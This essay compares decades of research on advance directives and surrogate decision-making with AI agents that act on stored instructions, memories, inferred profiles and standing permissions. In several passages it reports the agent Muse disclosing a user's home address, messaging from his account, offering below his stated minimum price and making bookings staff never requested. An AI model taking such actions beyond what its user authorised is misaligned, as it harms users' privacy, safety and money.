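# What advance directive research teaches about AI agents acting on stored user preferences

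## Advance directives, surrogates and AI agents that remember

An advance directive states what should be done, or who should decide, if the person making it later loses the ability to decide. Doctors and families use it when a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia, and researchers have studied for decades how well it works. AI agents, which take actions for a user such as buying, booking or sending messages, have begun to use a similar kind of record. They act partly on what the user said or did weeks or years before.

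Suppose a 76-year-old woman arrives at the hospital with severe pneumonia, too ill to understand questions. Ten years ago she signed a form refusing mechanical ventilation. It has one line about ventilators and doesn't mention pneumonia. Her doctors think she could probably go home after a week on a ventilator. Her daughter is sure that her mother was picturing permanent life on a machine when she signed, and adds that her mother now has two grandchildren she adores.

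Suppose a man tells his agent to book a flight to a conference in Lisbon. Two years ago, when he was paying for his own travel, he told it to choose the cheapest fare regardless of connections. The cheapest fare now has two stops and a night on an airport bench. His employer is paying this time, and he had back surgery in the spring. The agent has the old instruction, a calendar that shows the surgery, and a means of payment.

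Both instructions were sincere and clear on paper, but someone other than the author has to work out whether each one covers a situation the author may never have imagined. An agent can usually ask its user, whereas nobody can ask an incapacitated patient, and that difference changes who has the authority to decide. If the man answers that he wants the direct flight, his answer is an expressed present wish. If the agent only concludes from the surgery that he would rather fly direct, that is an inferred present wish, a conclusion drawn by another person or a machine about what he wants now.

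### Capacity, directives and surrogates

An advance directive has no effect while the patient has decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that capacity depends on how much information a decision requires a person to process, so someone may lose the ability to make a very complex medical choice and still decide well about everyday matters. For example, a patient with moderate dementia who is unable to weigh up chemotherapy might still be able to choose where to sit. Clinicians therefore have to assess capacity separately for each decision.

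A person can write two kinds of advance directive, one naming who should decide and the other, called a living will, stating treatment wishes. These wishes can be narrow, as in the encyclopedia's example "Do not prolong my life if I enter persistent vegetative state", or closer to a description of the person's character, as in its example of a self-described fighter who wants life-sustaining treatment to continue whatever happens. One person can do both, for example by naming a daughter and telling her what to refuse. Either kind of directive may result from advance care planning, the wider process of discussing and recording goals and wishes for future care.

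A surrogate makes decisions for a patient who lacks capacity. If the patient never named one, most US states direct clinicians to a standard ranking of relatives, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007). Both kinds of surrogate are instructed to make the decision the patient would have made if able, a standard that lawyers and ethicists call substituted judgment. Shalowitz and colleagues give the case of a comatose patient who may need dialysis. The surrogate must work out what this patient would have chosen in these circumstances. The surrogate's own willingness to accept dialysis is irrelevant, and so, strictly, is her view of whether it is wise.

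Under the other main standard, best interests, the decision-maker chooses what is best for the person. Courts and clinicians have traditionally applied it in a rather generic way, asking what a reasonable person would want and considering goods such as comfort and recovery. The encyclopedia attributes this to the fact that people mostly used the standard when they knew little about the patient. The concept itself doesn't require a generic approach. On any reasonable theory of well-being, much of what is good for a person is getting what they value, so a careful judgment of their interests has to consider their values too, and can end up much like substituted judgment.

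Substituted judgment still rests on respect for autonomy and best interests on beneficence, and the two standards sometimes lead to different decisions. If a patient has always refused blood transfusions on religious grounds, a surrogate using substituted judgment would refuse one for her, while a doctor considering only her survival and recovery would give it.

### The orthodox order of priority

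Ethicists and courts have mostly combined these standards into a single ranking, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the orthodox view:

1. If the patient left a living will, honour it, as an aid to substituted judgment.
2. If not, apply substituted judgment using what people know of the patient's past decisions and values.
3. If that is impossible, because nobody knows enough or because the patient never had capacity, use best interests.

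The argument for the ranking starts from the premise that doctors should defer to a competent patient's decisions about her own care, even decisions they think mistaken. The reason for deferring still holds after she loses capacity. She can no longer exercise her autonomy, but others can respect it by following the decision she made or reconstructing the one she would have made. They should turn to their own view of her welfare only when there is too little evidence of her wishes to do either. This argument relies on the claim that a person's earlier competent decision keeps its authority after she loses capacity, which is called precedent autonomy.

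In the first step, the surrogate honours the directive *as an aid to* substituted judgment. On that wording, the woman's line about ventilators is very strong evidence of what she would choose, and her daughter's account of what she meant by it is also evidence. Someone who treats the line as a command would give the daughter's account less weight. Doctors who withheld ventilation would be carrying out the woman's decision if she decided ten years ago to refuse it in every circumstance, including a treatable pneumonia. But she may have been thinking only of permanent dependence, in which case she made no decision about pneumonia. The ranking puts the directive first but doesn't settle whether it is evidence of what she would choose or a decision to be carried out.

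The legal background is American and fairly recent. *Quinlan* (New Jersey, 1976) and *Cruzan* (US Supreme Court, 1990) both involved young women who had permanently lost consciousness and whose families wanted to stop the treatment keeping them alive. Shalowitz and colleagues credit the two cases with helping to secure a right to refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance. Congress then passed the Patient Self-Determination Act in 1990, which required that patients be told they could put such wishes in a directive.

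These origins explain why none of the three steps in the ranking deals with what the person wants today. Lawyers first developed directives and substituted judgment for conditions like the persistent vegetative state, in which, as the encyclopedia notes, the patient has no current interests that could conflict with her former ones. The omission didn't matter for Quinlan and Cruzan, but it does for a patient with dementia who still enjoys her garden. It matters much more for a man at his keyboard, who can say what he wants now.

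### What an AI agent stores

Muse, which Meta launched in the United States in September 2026, is a fairly typical consumer agent. It runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud, where it can open a browser, fill in forms, book travel and negotiate with a seller, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can also make suggestions unprompted and act on details that a person mentioned only once. Users can tell it to "forget" specific things. People sign living wills deliberately, but a passing remark to Muse about a friend's diet can affect a dinner invitation two months later, even if the user didn't mean it as an instruction.

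A stored preference is anything an agent keeps about what its user wants. The simplest kind, and the one most like a living will, is an explicit instruction that the user gives deliberately, such as "never accept less than this price" or "always book an aisle seat."

Memories saved from conversation are looser. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has had them since April 2024, so a saved preference could now be two years old. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version wrote memories only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI concedes that these memories tend to become incorrect or irrelevant over time. For AI agents, a stored preference is stale if the person no longer holds it or it no longer fits their circumstances. The man's rule about cheap fares may be stale in either way. He may have stopped caring about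 the money, or he may care as much as ever but be unable to sit on the bench because of his back.

Some software also builds user profiles on its own. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws memories from past chats without a request from the user, and in 2026 it released a much more capable version. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a continuous prose portrait with sections on topics such as work, hobbies and travel. OpenAI gives the example of a user planning a few free days in Singapore whose earlier travel chats suggest that they enjoy wildlife photography, prefer hotels with strong air conditioning and like a quiet dinner better than a crowded bar. The sample answer treats air conditioning as a "hard gate" for choosing a hotel. This user may really be that strict, but a preference can become a requirement on its way from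 conversation to profile to plan, and the user may never notice unless they open the summary page where OpenAI lets them read and correct the portrait.

Developers have a practical reason to rely on inference. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of the field, separate explicit preferences, which users state directly, from implicit ones, which a system infers from behaviour or context. Explicit preferences are informative but sparse, because people state few of them, and designers make up the shortage with implicit ones. The survey describes a personalised agent as a policy

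π(aₜ | sₜ, hₜ, pᵤ)

in which the agent chooses an action aₜ at step t given three things: the situation it can observe, sₜ, which includes the user's latest request; its own internal state, hₜ, which includes any memories it has retrieved; and a representation pᵤ of what user u prefers. The agent has to estimate that representation from the data it has collected about the user, so what it acts on is always a reconstruction. The latest request and the old preference both feed into the choice, and the formula has no rule for a clash between them. Each developer has to supply one, or leave the model to improvise. Medicine does at least have a ranking, though one written for people who make no latest request.

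Xu and colleagues also divide the data by time. The agent uses historical data, gathered before a task begins, to learn who the user is, and interaction data, gathered during the task, to decide how to act. In practice, these uses are likely to overlap. The instruction about cheap fares is historical data, but it is about to determine a purchase.

### Standing permissions

The fourth thing an agent stores is a permission, which covers what the agent may do rather than what the user likes. Among medical directives, it most resembles one that names a surrogate, because both grant authority and may give little guidance on how to use it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that a Muse user can limit a permission to a single task, service, transaction or period of time. A separate program, Sentinel, checks each action Muse proposes and allows it, blocks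 it or refers it to the user. Lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised go ahead without Muse asking again. Meta's executives defended this by saying that people who must approve every small step start approving by reflex.

The rules for spending money are stricter, at least for now. When Muse pays through Link, the digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe, the user approves the total of every purchase, according to Stripe. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, from earlier in 2026, Stripe had already said it planned to relax this by letting people set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without further approval. Existing legal categories cover such arrangements. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, distinguishes express authority, such as an order for two named concert tickets at a maximum price, from implied authority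 to use some discretion, such as an order for the regular groceries every Sunday. Payment companies are also developing signed digital "mandates" to prove what a user authorised.

A permission can remain in force after the user's wishes change. Fortune (2026) described how this happens in online shopping. A user authorises an application to buy from a retailer, and the application obtains an access token, a digital pass that the retailer's system accepts. Weeks later, the user tells the agent to search but not to buy. The token still works, so if the agent tries to check out, the retailer completes the sale. The user has stated their present wish plainly, but the retailer never receives it.

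*AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes a subtler version, which happened to Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, in September 2026. Robb had let Muse sell his computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without his knowledge, Muse agreed a deal, gave the buyer his home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent a message from Robb's account saying that Robb was there. Meta traced the disclosure to "always allow" permissions that Robb had granted at the start and a reply template containing his pickup address. He had assumed that the agent would check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address.

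With another item, Muse appeared to tell a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than his stated minimum. Meta acknowledged this error. With the address, the agent stayed within the permission as recorded, but that permission was wider than Robb had understood. Following his instructions more closely would have prevented the pricing error but not the address problem, which is the one the ventilator patient's doctors would recognise.

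### How the two problems correspond

| | Patient without capacity | User of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Record | A living will, a form naming a surrogate, or both | Explicit instructions, saved memories, inferred profiles, standing permissions |
| Author | The patient, deliberately, while able to decide | The user for instructions and permissions; often the software for memories and profiles |
| Interpreter | The surrogate, with the clinicians | The agent, within limits set by its developer |
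| Change of circumstances | A new illness or treatment, a changed family, the loss of capacity itself | A new job, budget, state of health or travelling companion |
| Cost of error | Death, or prolonged treatment, against the patient's wishes; often irreversible | Usually money and time, sometimes privacy or safety; often reversible |

The orthodox ranking also applies to the Lisbon flight. The agent would look first for an instruction, then infer a choice from the man's past bookings and conversations, and if it knew nothing about him, it would pick a flight that suits most people. If the agent follows the ranking literally, he spends the night on the bench. He might avoid that if the agent uses the ranking to help work out what he would choose.

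The comparison is weakest in the author row. A surrogate reads a document that the patient wrote or at least signed, whereas an agent often reads a profile that other software wrote and the user may never have looked at. That profile can also pass from one product to another. OpenAI's agents, called dots, start with context from ChatGPT's memory, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, so something a user typed while idly comparing hotels can become background for an assistant that acts. Dots have been available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide since 2 December 2026, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Users can stop ChatGPT and their dot from sharing memory, but Grantham-Philips notes that this does not automatically delete what the dot has already received.

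Most individual errors by agents can be corrected for little or no money. Muse's purchases through Link come with free returns on eligible goods, and an airline will often change a ticket for a fee. But the disclosure of Robb's address to a stranger can't be undone. Insiders are also surprised by what agents do, not only outsiders who misread the settings. PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) reports complaints from Meta's own employees that Muse had taken actions they never requested. A living will is used perhaps once, at the end of a patient's life, with a doctor and a relative in the room, whereas an agent may consult its stored preferences many times a day, mostly with nobody watching.

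## What a written instruction captures and whether it is used

The woman with pneumonia can benefit from her instruction about ventilators only if several steps succeeded over ten years. She had to know what she would want and write it in words a stranger could apply. The form had to reach this hospital, and now someone has to find it, read it and decide that it covers pneumonia.

Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, argued that this sequence hardly ever holds together. They named five conditions for living wills to work as their advocates hope:

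1. People have living wills.
2. They have decided what treatment they would want.
3. They have stated it accurately and clearly.
4. The document reaches whoever is making the decision.
5. That person understands it and follows it.

They take the conditions in turn, each time assuming the earlier ones are met, and conclude that living wills fail all five and that neither redrafting nor education can fix them. If each condition were met four times in five, independently of the others, all five would be met about a third of the time. They oppose the policy of urging everyone to sign a living will, but would still consider one for a patient whose illness is plain, whose crisis is close and whose wishes are specific and strong.

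The first condition now looks like the weakest part of their case. They put the share of Americans with a living will at roughly 18 percent. They doubted that ignorance explained the low figure, since in two large studies more than 70 percent of patients preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to family and doctors. But the people who end up needing a directive are much more likely to have one. In *Advance directives and outcomes of surrogate decision making before death* (2010), Silveira, Kim and Langa studied 3,746 Americans who had died at 60 or older. Among those who had faced a treatment decision after losing capacity, 67.6 percent had an advance directive of some kind.

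### Imagining the situation and finding the words

The second condition is harder to satisfy. Patients struggle with decisions about an illness they already have, and a living will requires them to decide about an unknown illness, with unknown treatments, at an unknown date. Doctors help less than one might hope. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a study in which James Tulsky and colleagues recorded experienced clinicians discussing directives with their patients. The median conversation lasted 5.6 minutes, of which the doctor spoke for 3.9. The discussions dealt almost entirely with hopeless cases and very hopeful ones, so they mostly left out cases in between, such as a week on a ventilator with a decent chance of going home.

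Wording also changes the answers. In another study they cite, 201 elderly people considered the same treatment under different descriptions. When the description was negative, 12 percent wanted it. With the wording of a directive already in use the figure was 18 percent, and with a positive description 30 percent. Over three-quarters of them changed their minds at least once as the description changed. (Wishes also change over the years after people record them, which is a separate problem.)

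In *Advance Care Planning (ACP) vs. Advance Serious Illness Preparations and Planning (ASIPP)*, a clinician describes a case very like the pneumonia patient's. A fit older woman said, "I would never want to be on machines." When the clinician asked whether she would accept them temporarily if she was likely to recover, she lost her certainty and nearly panicked. She had meant what she said, but had apparently never considered temporary use.

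Even someone with a settled wish has to put it into words. Schneider has asked people what their living wills say, and the most common answer was simply "It says I don't want to be a vegetable." Twenty years later, in Kusterbeck (2024), *Patients' Advance Care Planning Sometimes Is Disregarded*, Stuart Finder, who directs a hospital ethics centre in Los Angeles, used "vegetable" as his example of an unclear instruction. One patient might accept permanent dependence on a machine as long as they could still do some particular activity, and another might not.

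The earliest living wills stated wishes in general terms, and doctors couldn't apply them. Longer questionnaires followed, with more specific questions than most patients could understand. Then came the "values history", which described the patient's beliefs so that others could infer the answers. Fagerlin and Schneider think the trade-off between being too general to apply and too detailed to understand is inescapable. They compare writing a directive to drafting a statute, where the author must choose a rule, imagine every circumstance in which it might apply, and find language that covers those circumstances and no others. Legislators can't do this either, which is why courts interpret statutes. The Lisbon traveller's instruction to take the cheapest fare "regardless of connections" is specific, but it fails because he didn't consider that he might have a bad back.

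### How the form shapes the wish

In *Default Options In Advance Directives*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) tested how much a patient's recorded wishes depend on the form used to record them. They recruited 132 outpatients aged 50 or over with incurable chest diseases, mainly lung cancer and chronic lung disease, and randomly gave each patient one of three legally valid directives. All three offered the same options, but one had an X already marking comfort-focused care, another had an X marking life-extending care, and the third had no marks. A patient who disagreed with a marked option could cross it out and initial a different one.

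Among the 94 patients in the main analysis, all of whom returned a completed form, the share choosing comfort was:

| Form | Chose comfort as the overall goal | Chose to forgo a feeding tube |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort already marked | 77% | 54% |
| Nothing marked | 61% | 45% |
| Life extension already marked | 43% | 26% |

So 43 percent chose comfort even when they had to cross something out, and 23 percent declined it even when it was the easy option. On a simple reading, the recorded goal of the remaining third or so depended on which form they received. The effect is smaller if one includes everyone in the trial and counts patients who never returned a form as not choosing comfort. The shares choosing comfort are then 50, 47 and 31 percent. The trial was also small and took place in a single health system.

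In a telephone debriefing, an investigator explained the defaults and the purpose of the study to the patients, read their choices back and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only two of 95 reconsidered, and neither changed a treatment choice. Halpern and colleagues infer that many seriously ill people have no deep-seated preference about such care. Some patients may simply not have wanted to reopen an unpleasant subject, but defaults don't depend on secrecy. In *Warning* (2017), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues told people about the default either before or after they completed a hypothetical directive, and the effect persisted. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports that when cancer patients in China were given similar forms, 66 percent kept a life-extending option that was already marked, while 37.2 percent chose it on an unmarked form.

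More reflection may not help much. The randomised trial *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* encouraged some seriously ill hospital patients to deliberate and forced others to answer by intuition. The two groups expressed similar preferences.

An AI agent's settings page is also a form with defaults. If a developer turned on a permission by default and the user never changed it, the setting is weak evidence that the user wants the permission on.

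### Finding the document and deciding that it applies

Directives often don't reach the people treating the patient. According to Fagerlin and Schneider, 62 percent of patients don't give their living will to their doctor. When researchers checked the hospital charts of 182 patients who had completed one, only 16 percent contained the form. Directives can still be hard to find in electronic records. Kusterbeck's interviewees say that later progress notes bury patients' wishes and that hospital systems file directives in different places.

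In intensive care, whether the hospital has a patient's advance directive seems to matter more than whether the patient has written one. The ethnographic study *Do Advance Directives Direct?* (2015) compared patients in two units and found modest differences in decisions only when the directive was in the hospital chart. Patients who said they had a copy at home fared no differently from patients without a directive.

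But filing the document doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Teno, Lynn and colleagues (1997), in *Advance directives for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, followed 9,105 patients at five American teaching hospitals before and after the Patient Self-Determination Act took effect. Before the Act, medical records mentioned 6 percent of the patients' existing directives. Afterwards they mentioned 35 percent, and an average of 78 percent among patients who also had help from a specially trained nurse. Resuscitation decisions did not change significantly. By the second week, only one doctor in four knew that the patient had a directive.

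In a companion paper, Teno, Licks and colleagues (1997), *Do advance directives provide instructions that direct care?*, the same group read the documents themselves. From the records of 4,804 patients they collected 688 directives, two-thirds of which were powers of attorney, forms that name a surrogate. Ninety contained any instruction beyond naming someone or repeating a standard living will. Thirty-six gave specific instructions about life-sustaining treatment, and 22 of those told doctors to forgo it in the patient's current condition. The patient's treatment matched the instruction in nine cases. (In two others, the patient may have changed course after talking to staff.)

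Doctors rarely defy advance directives deliberately. Fagerlin and Schneider quote further work by Teno's team, who found that staff and families didn't treat a directive as applicable until the patient was "absolutely, hopelessly ill", by which time further treatment usually looked pointless anyway. That point is hard to predict. On the day before they die, patients with heart failure typically still have an estimated 50% chance of living six more months.

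Software prevents most of the loss of stored instructions, because an agent can search everything it has kept about a user in moments. But judging whether an instruction applies today is as hard for the agent as it is for a doctor reading an advance directive.

### Whether directives change care

The nurse-assisted patients were part of SUPPORT, one of the largest attempts to improve communication about patients' wishes near the end of life. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) began with a two-year observational study of 4,301 patients. Only 47 percent of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and doctors wrote 46 percent of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of death.

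The researchers then ran a controlled trial with another 4,804 patients, randomising by doctors' specialty groups. Doctors in the intervention group received estimates of each patient's chances of survival and disability. A nurse met patients, families and staff repeatedly to draw out preferences and encourage planning. The intervention improved none of its five target outcomes, which included the timing of do-not-resuscitate orders, doctors' knowledge of their patients' wishes, and time spent in intensive care or on a ventilator before death. Forty percent of patients in the intervention group discussed CPR preferences with a doctor, compared with 37 percent of controls. *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* considers several explanations, including that doctors too readily ignored the nurses, that the whole approach was "too polite", and that better individual decisions were the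 wrong thing to aim for.

Silveira and colleagues reported much better results. Among people whose living wills asked for comfort care, 97.1 percent received it, and among those who asked for limited care, 83.2 percent received that. The odds of receiving all possible treatment were about a third as high for people with living wills as for people without them.

These figures are based on what relatives or others close to the dead person remembered of both the wishes and the care. People who write living wills may also differ from those who don't, for instance by talking more to their families. In the same data, people who had named a surrogate also had lower odds of receiving all possible treatment, even though naming a surrogate doesn't state a treatment wish. The surrogates may have argued well on their behalf, or people who prepare may also tend to want less treatment. Almost everybody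 with a living will wanted limited treatment, so the data offer little evidence on whether a document can secure all possible treatment. Only ten people had asked for it, and five received it.

The two studies are partly compatible, because SUPPORT enrolled patients who were already in hospital, and a directive may have some of its effect by keeping people out. Still, a randomised trial deserves more weight than recollections gathered after a death. Directives probably have some effect for people who want less treatment, but a much smaller one than one would infer from the 97 percent figure.

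### The dispute over advance care planning

*What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (Morrison, Meier and Arnold, 2021) argued that the conversations around directives fail as well as the forms. The criticism stung because all three writers were prominent in palliative care, the specialty that had promoted such planning. Sean Morrison had already provoked the field with an editorial calling advance care planning "clear, simple, and wrong". Some colleagues were partly persuaded. In *Advance Care Planning?*, Rosielle (2021) recalled asking a mostly palliative care audience how often they felt thankful that a patient had a directive, and getting mainly shrugs.

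The three doctors extended Fagerlin and Schneider's chain to eight steps. The new steps include having clinicians skilled enough to draw out a patient's values, surrogates who set their own feelings aside, and health systems willing to pay for the care patients want. The doctors cited an overview of 80 systematic reviews that found no evidence that planning made care more likely to match patients' goals. They also cited five later trials, with about 15,000 participants in total, that showed no meaningful benefit. One of the five, a larger study of default options by Halpern's group, compared versions of a directive with each other, so it is poor evidence about whether planning helps, and the other four are stronger evidence.

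Morrison, Meier and Arnold also argued that planning can do harm. In overwhelmed hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, staff sometimes made treatment decisions from written documents when they could have talked to the patient or surrogate. This may be the most relevant warning in the dispute for AI agents, because a stored preference gives an agent a reason not to ask, even though its user is nearly always available. Morrison, Meier and Arnold recommended that people appoint a trusted surrogate in advance and that the remaining effort go into better conversations when a real decision arrives. Fagerlin and Schneider had similarly recommended powers of attorney, which require fewer and simpler choices of the patient and leave the decision to someone who can see the situation.

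Critics replied that the remedy for bad planning was better planning. *The development and feasibility study of Multidisciplinary Timely Undertaken Advance Care Planning*, which describes an outpatient programme, argues that clinicians should help patients record the context of their wishes. Rebecca Sudore, a geriatrician who co-wrote a published response to the article, debated Morrison and Arnold on the GeriPal podcast. She said no sensible person would have expected a checkbox form to repair a failing health system, and she was happy to see more conversations and fewer forms. But her ally Susan Hickman gave a good example for the other side. She had seen a nursing home resident's medical order form that specified comfort measures and had been on file for seven years, and staff had followed it all that time.

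### Preparing people for the decision

Sudore's alternative dates from 2010, when she and Terri Fried proposed in *Redefining the "Planning" in Advance Care Planning* that patients and surrogates should prepare to make decisions later rather than make them in advance. On the podcast she described the aim as learning who a person is and what makes life meaningful to them. Surrogates need preparation too, because some arrive at an intensive care meeting without knowing that the patient named them on a form.

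If the woman with pneumonia had prepared this way, she would have told her daughter what frightened her about machines and what she would put up with to get home. Her daughter and the doctors, knowing the prognosis, would then decide about one week on a ventilator. They would still use what she had said years ago, as an explanation of her values. An agent could do something similar by storing the Lisbon traveller's rule along with his reason for wanting cheap fares, which was that he was paying for them himself.

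Malhotra (2024), in *Reimagining and rebranding advance care planning*, proposes renaming the practice "Advance Care Preparation". In Malhotra's reading of the trials, planning produced care that matched patients' goals only in studies of people who were about to die. Such patients have little left to imagine about the circumstances they are planning for. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, also favour preparation, because seriously ill people's wishes keep changing.

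Preparation is the more sensible goal, but its supporters haven't yet shown that it works. If planning is no longer meant to make care match a person's recorded wishes, a trial that finds care didn't match them can't count against it. Malhotra accepts that researchers still need to develop ways to measure whether people are better prepared.

### Telling an agent or showing it

People who can't put a preference into words may still reveal it through their choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI agent learns more from its user's instructions or past decisions. Their opening example is a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a dreadful layover.

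The analysis covered 267 American adults recruited online. Each chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote a prompt telling an agent how to make similar choices. They could look back at their choices while writing, and they had a financial reason to write well because the agent's decisions might determine their bonus. They then made 13 new choices. One copy of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict these from the prompt alone, and another from the 13 earlier choices alone.

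| What the agent had | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

The three-point advantage of choices over prompts is statistically solid but modest. Compared with the first row, where the agent guessed without knowing anything about the particular user, the prompt added six points and the choices added nine. Two choices from the harder questions matched a prompt, but two from the easy questions got the agent only to 68 percent.

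The prompts fell short mainly because of how people wrote them. AI-written prompts did about as well as the choices, so words could convey the information, but most people didn't find the right words. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, against 1,546 for the AI's. Prompts did worst for people whose choices broke a standard rule of decision theory. Suppose someone prefers a certain prize M to an 80 percent chance of a larger prize H. If we cut both probabilities to a quarter, the options become a 25 percent chance of M and a 20 percent chance of H. Expected utility theory implies that the person should still prefer M, but many people switch to H. Each reversal of this or a related kind was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for the prompt-based agent and 2.6 for the choice-based one. The two agents did about equally well for people with no reversals. Ellis and Huang suggest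 that more complicated preferences are harder to put into words, even though people apply them easily when they choose.

Participants also couldn't tell which method suited them. When they had to pick one agent to act for them, 56 percent of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. When an agent had both the prompt and the choices and they conflicted, Claude followed the prompt 67 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed it 49 percent. People in medicine have debated for decades how to rank a statement against other evidence of a person's wishes, but here the ranking depended on the model and the user had no say in it.

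A lottery is a clean test because the prizes and probabilities are on the screen and the description can be checked against the person's actual choice. It shows that something is lost when people write down even a fairly simple preference, mostly a taste for risk. It can't show how written descriptions would compare with inferences from choices in travel or medical care, where people care about many things at once. Those preferences would be harder to describe, but also harder to infer from a handful of choices.

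The experiment also lasted about 27 minutes, so it didn't cover changes in people's lives such as a new job or surgery. Thirteen old bookings at the cheapest fare would teach an agent to book the Lisbon traveller the cheapest fare again, which would put him on the bench, while one sentence about his back and his employer would get him a direct flight. A patient facing a ventilator for the first time has no earlier choices of that kind to learn from. Some instructions set limits rather than predict what a person would choose. Matt Robb's minimum price for the item he was selling limited what Muse could agree to, and even a perfect prediction that he would take $100 less wouldn't have given Muse permission to offer it.

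## How much treatment preferences change over time

Even if the woman with pneumonia had known exactly what she wanted ten years ago and had stated it perfectly, she could have changed her mind since. Researchers study how often this happens by asking people the same treatment questions months or years apart, and two reviews of their work seem to contradict each other.

In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) found 59 relevant articles, 24 of which had enough data to show how stable preferences were. In 17 of the 24, more than 70 percent of preferences were stable. Murali and colleagues covered 25 later studies with 5,711 seriously ill patients, and in ten of those studies at least half the patients changed their preferences.

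### Why the reviews disagree

The two results are closer than they seem. A study in which 40 percent of patients changed their preferences would fall short of both the first review's 70 percent threshold for stability and the second review's 50 percent threshold for change.

The reviews also measured stability differently. Auriemma and colleagues used either the share of people whose preferences didn't change or the share of preferences that didn't change, depending on what each study offered. Murali and colleagues classed a patient as unstable after any change at any point, and took the highest figure when a study gave several. If a patient answers ten questions twice and changes one answer, 90 percent of her preferences are stable by Auriemma's second measure, but Murali's method classes her as unstable.

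Auriemma and colleagues found that hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients generally had more stable preferences than older adults without serious illness, so the rest of the difference between the reviews is probably not because everyone in the later one was seriously ill. The kind of preference may matter more. The later review included studies of where patients wanted to die, which the earlier one left out, and those preferences seem to change a lot. In a policy brief, Duke-NUS, a medical school in Singapore, reports that more than a quarter of 466 patients with advanced cancer changed their preferred place of death every six months.

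The biggest difference between the reviews is probably how many times researchers asked people about their preferences. Murali and colleagues say the earlier reviews relied on studies with only two assessments, a short time apart. Twelve of the 25 studies they reviewed had more than two, and some had as many as seven.

### Asking more often finds more change

The share of people who have "changed at least once" can only go up as researchers keep asking. If each new answer has a probability *p* of differing from the one before, the share after *n* re-askings is

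1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If people have a 15 percent chance (*p*) of changing their answer each time they are asked again, 15 percent will have changed at least once after one re-asking, 39 percent after three and 62 percent after six, even though they are equally changeable in all three cases.

The figure would rise even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose everyone has a fixed wish but answers contrary to it 8 percent of the time because they are tired, misread the question or are nearly indifferent. Two answers from the same person would then differ about 15 percent of the time, as before.

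| Share who have "changed at least once" | One re-asking | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer has a 15% chance of differing from the last | 15% | 39% | 62% |
| Wishes never change, but 8% of answers come out wrong | 15% | 28% | 44% |

Murali and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 15 studies they rated as good quality. Each additional assessment was associated with a 7 percentage point increase in the share of patients whose preferences changed (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 12). The rows of the table rise by an average of 9 and 6 points per re-asking between one and six re-askings, so a slope of 7 is about what a modest, steady rate of different answers would produce.

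The same regression showed no significant link between change and the time between assessments, but time could still matter. The estimate was 5 points more per extra month, with an interval from 1 point fewer to 11 points more, which is compatible with no effect and with an enormous one. The result for total length of follow-up is more informative, with an estimate close to zero and an interval that works out at between 7 points fewer and 8 points more per extra year. But Murali and colleagues call the regression exploratory, and it compares whole studies, takes one factor at a time and has only 15 data points, some from the same trials.

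At least one small study did find more change after longer gaps. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* summarises this study, in which Lisa Lockhart and colleagues (2001) asked 50 older people to judge seven states of impaired health, such as coma or confinement to bed, and asked them again 5 to 16 months later. For five of the states, about 30 percent changed their view on whether they would want to live in that state or die.

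### Lasting change, fluctuation and noise

A person who gives a new answer may have changed her mind for good, which makes the stored record wrong. She may instead be having a bad week, which makes the record wrong for a while. Or she may have been close to undecided both times, in which case the difference is noise and doesn't make the record wrong.

The Johns Hopkins Precursors Study, which follows physicians, is the best source on lasting change. According to NEJM Clinician, researchers asked 818 of the physicians in 1999, and again three years later, which treatments they would want if irreversible brain damage left them unable to recognise people or speak understandably, but not terminally ill. In *Advance directives, medical conditions, and preferences for end-of-life care among physicians*, Gallo, Abshire and colleagues extended the follow-up to 12 years and 898 physicians, whom they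 sorted into three classes by their whole pattern of answers. Of these physicians, 61 percent declined most interventions, 14 percent wanted most of them, and 25 percent declined most but would accept intravenous fluids and antibiotics. One stray answer needn't move a physician to another class, so moves between classes are more likely to reflect real changes in preference. Physicians did move between classes, and the probability of each kind of move stayed the same throughout the 12 years. They were mostly older white men who had trained at one medical school and knew what the treatments involved, so other people may well be less consistent.

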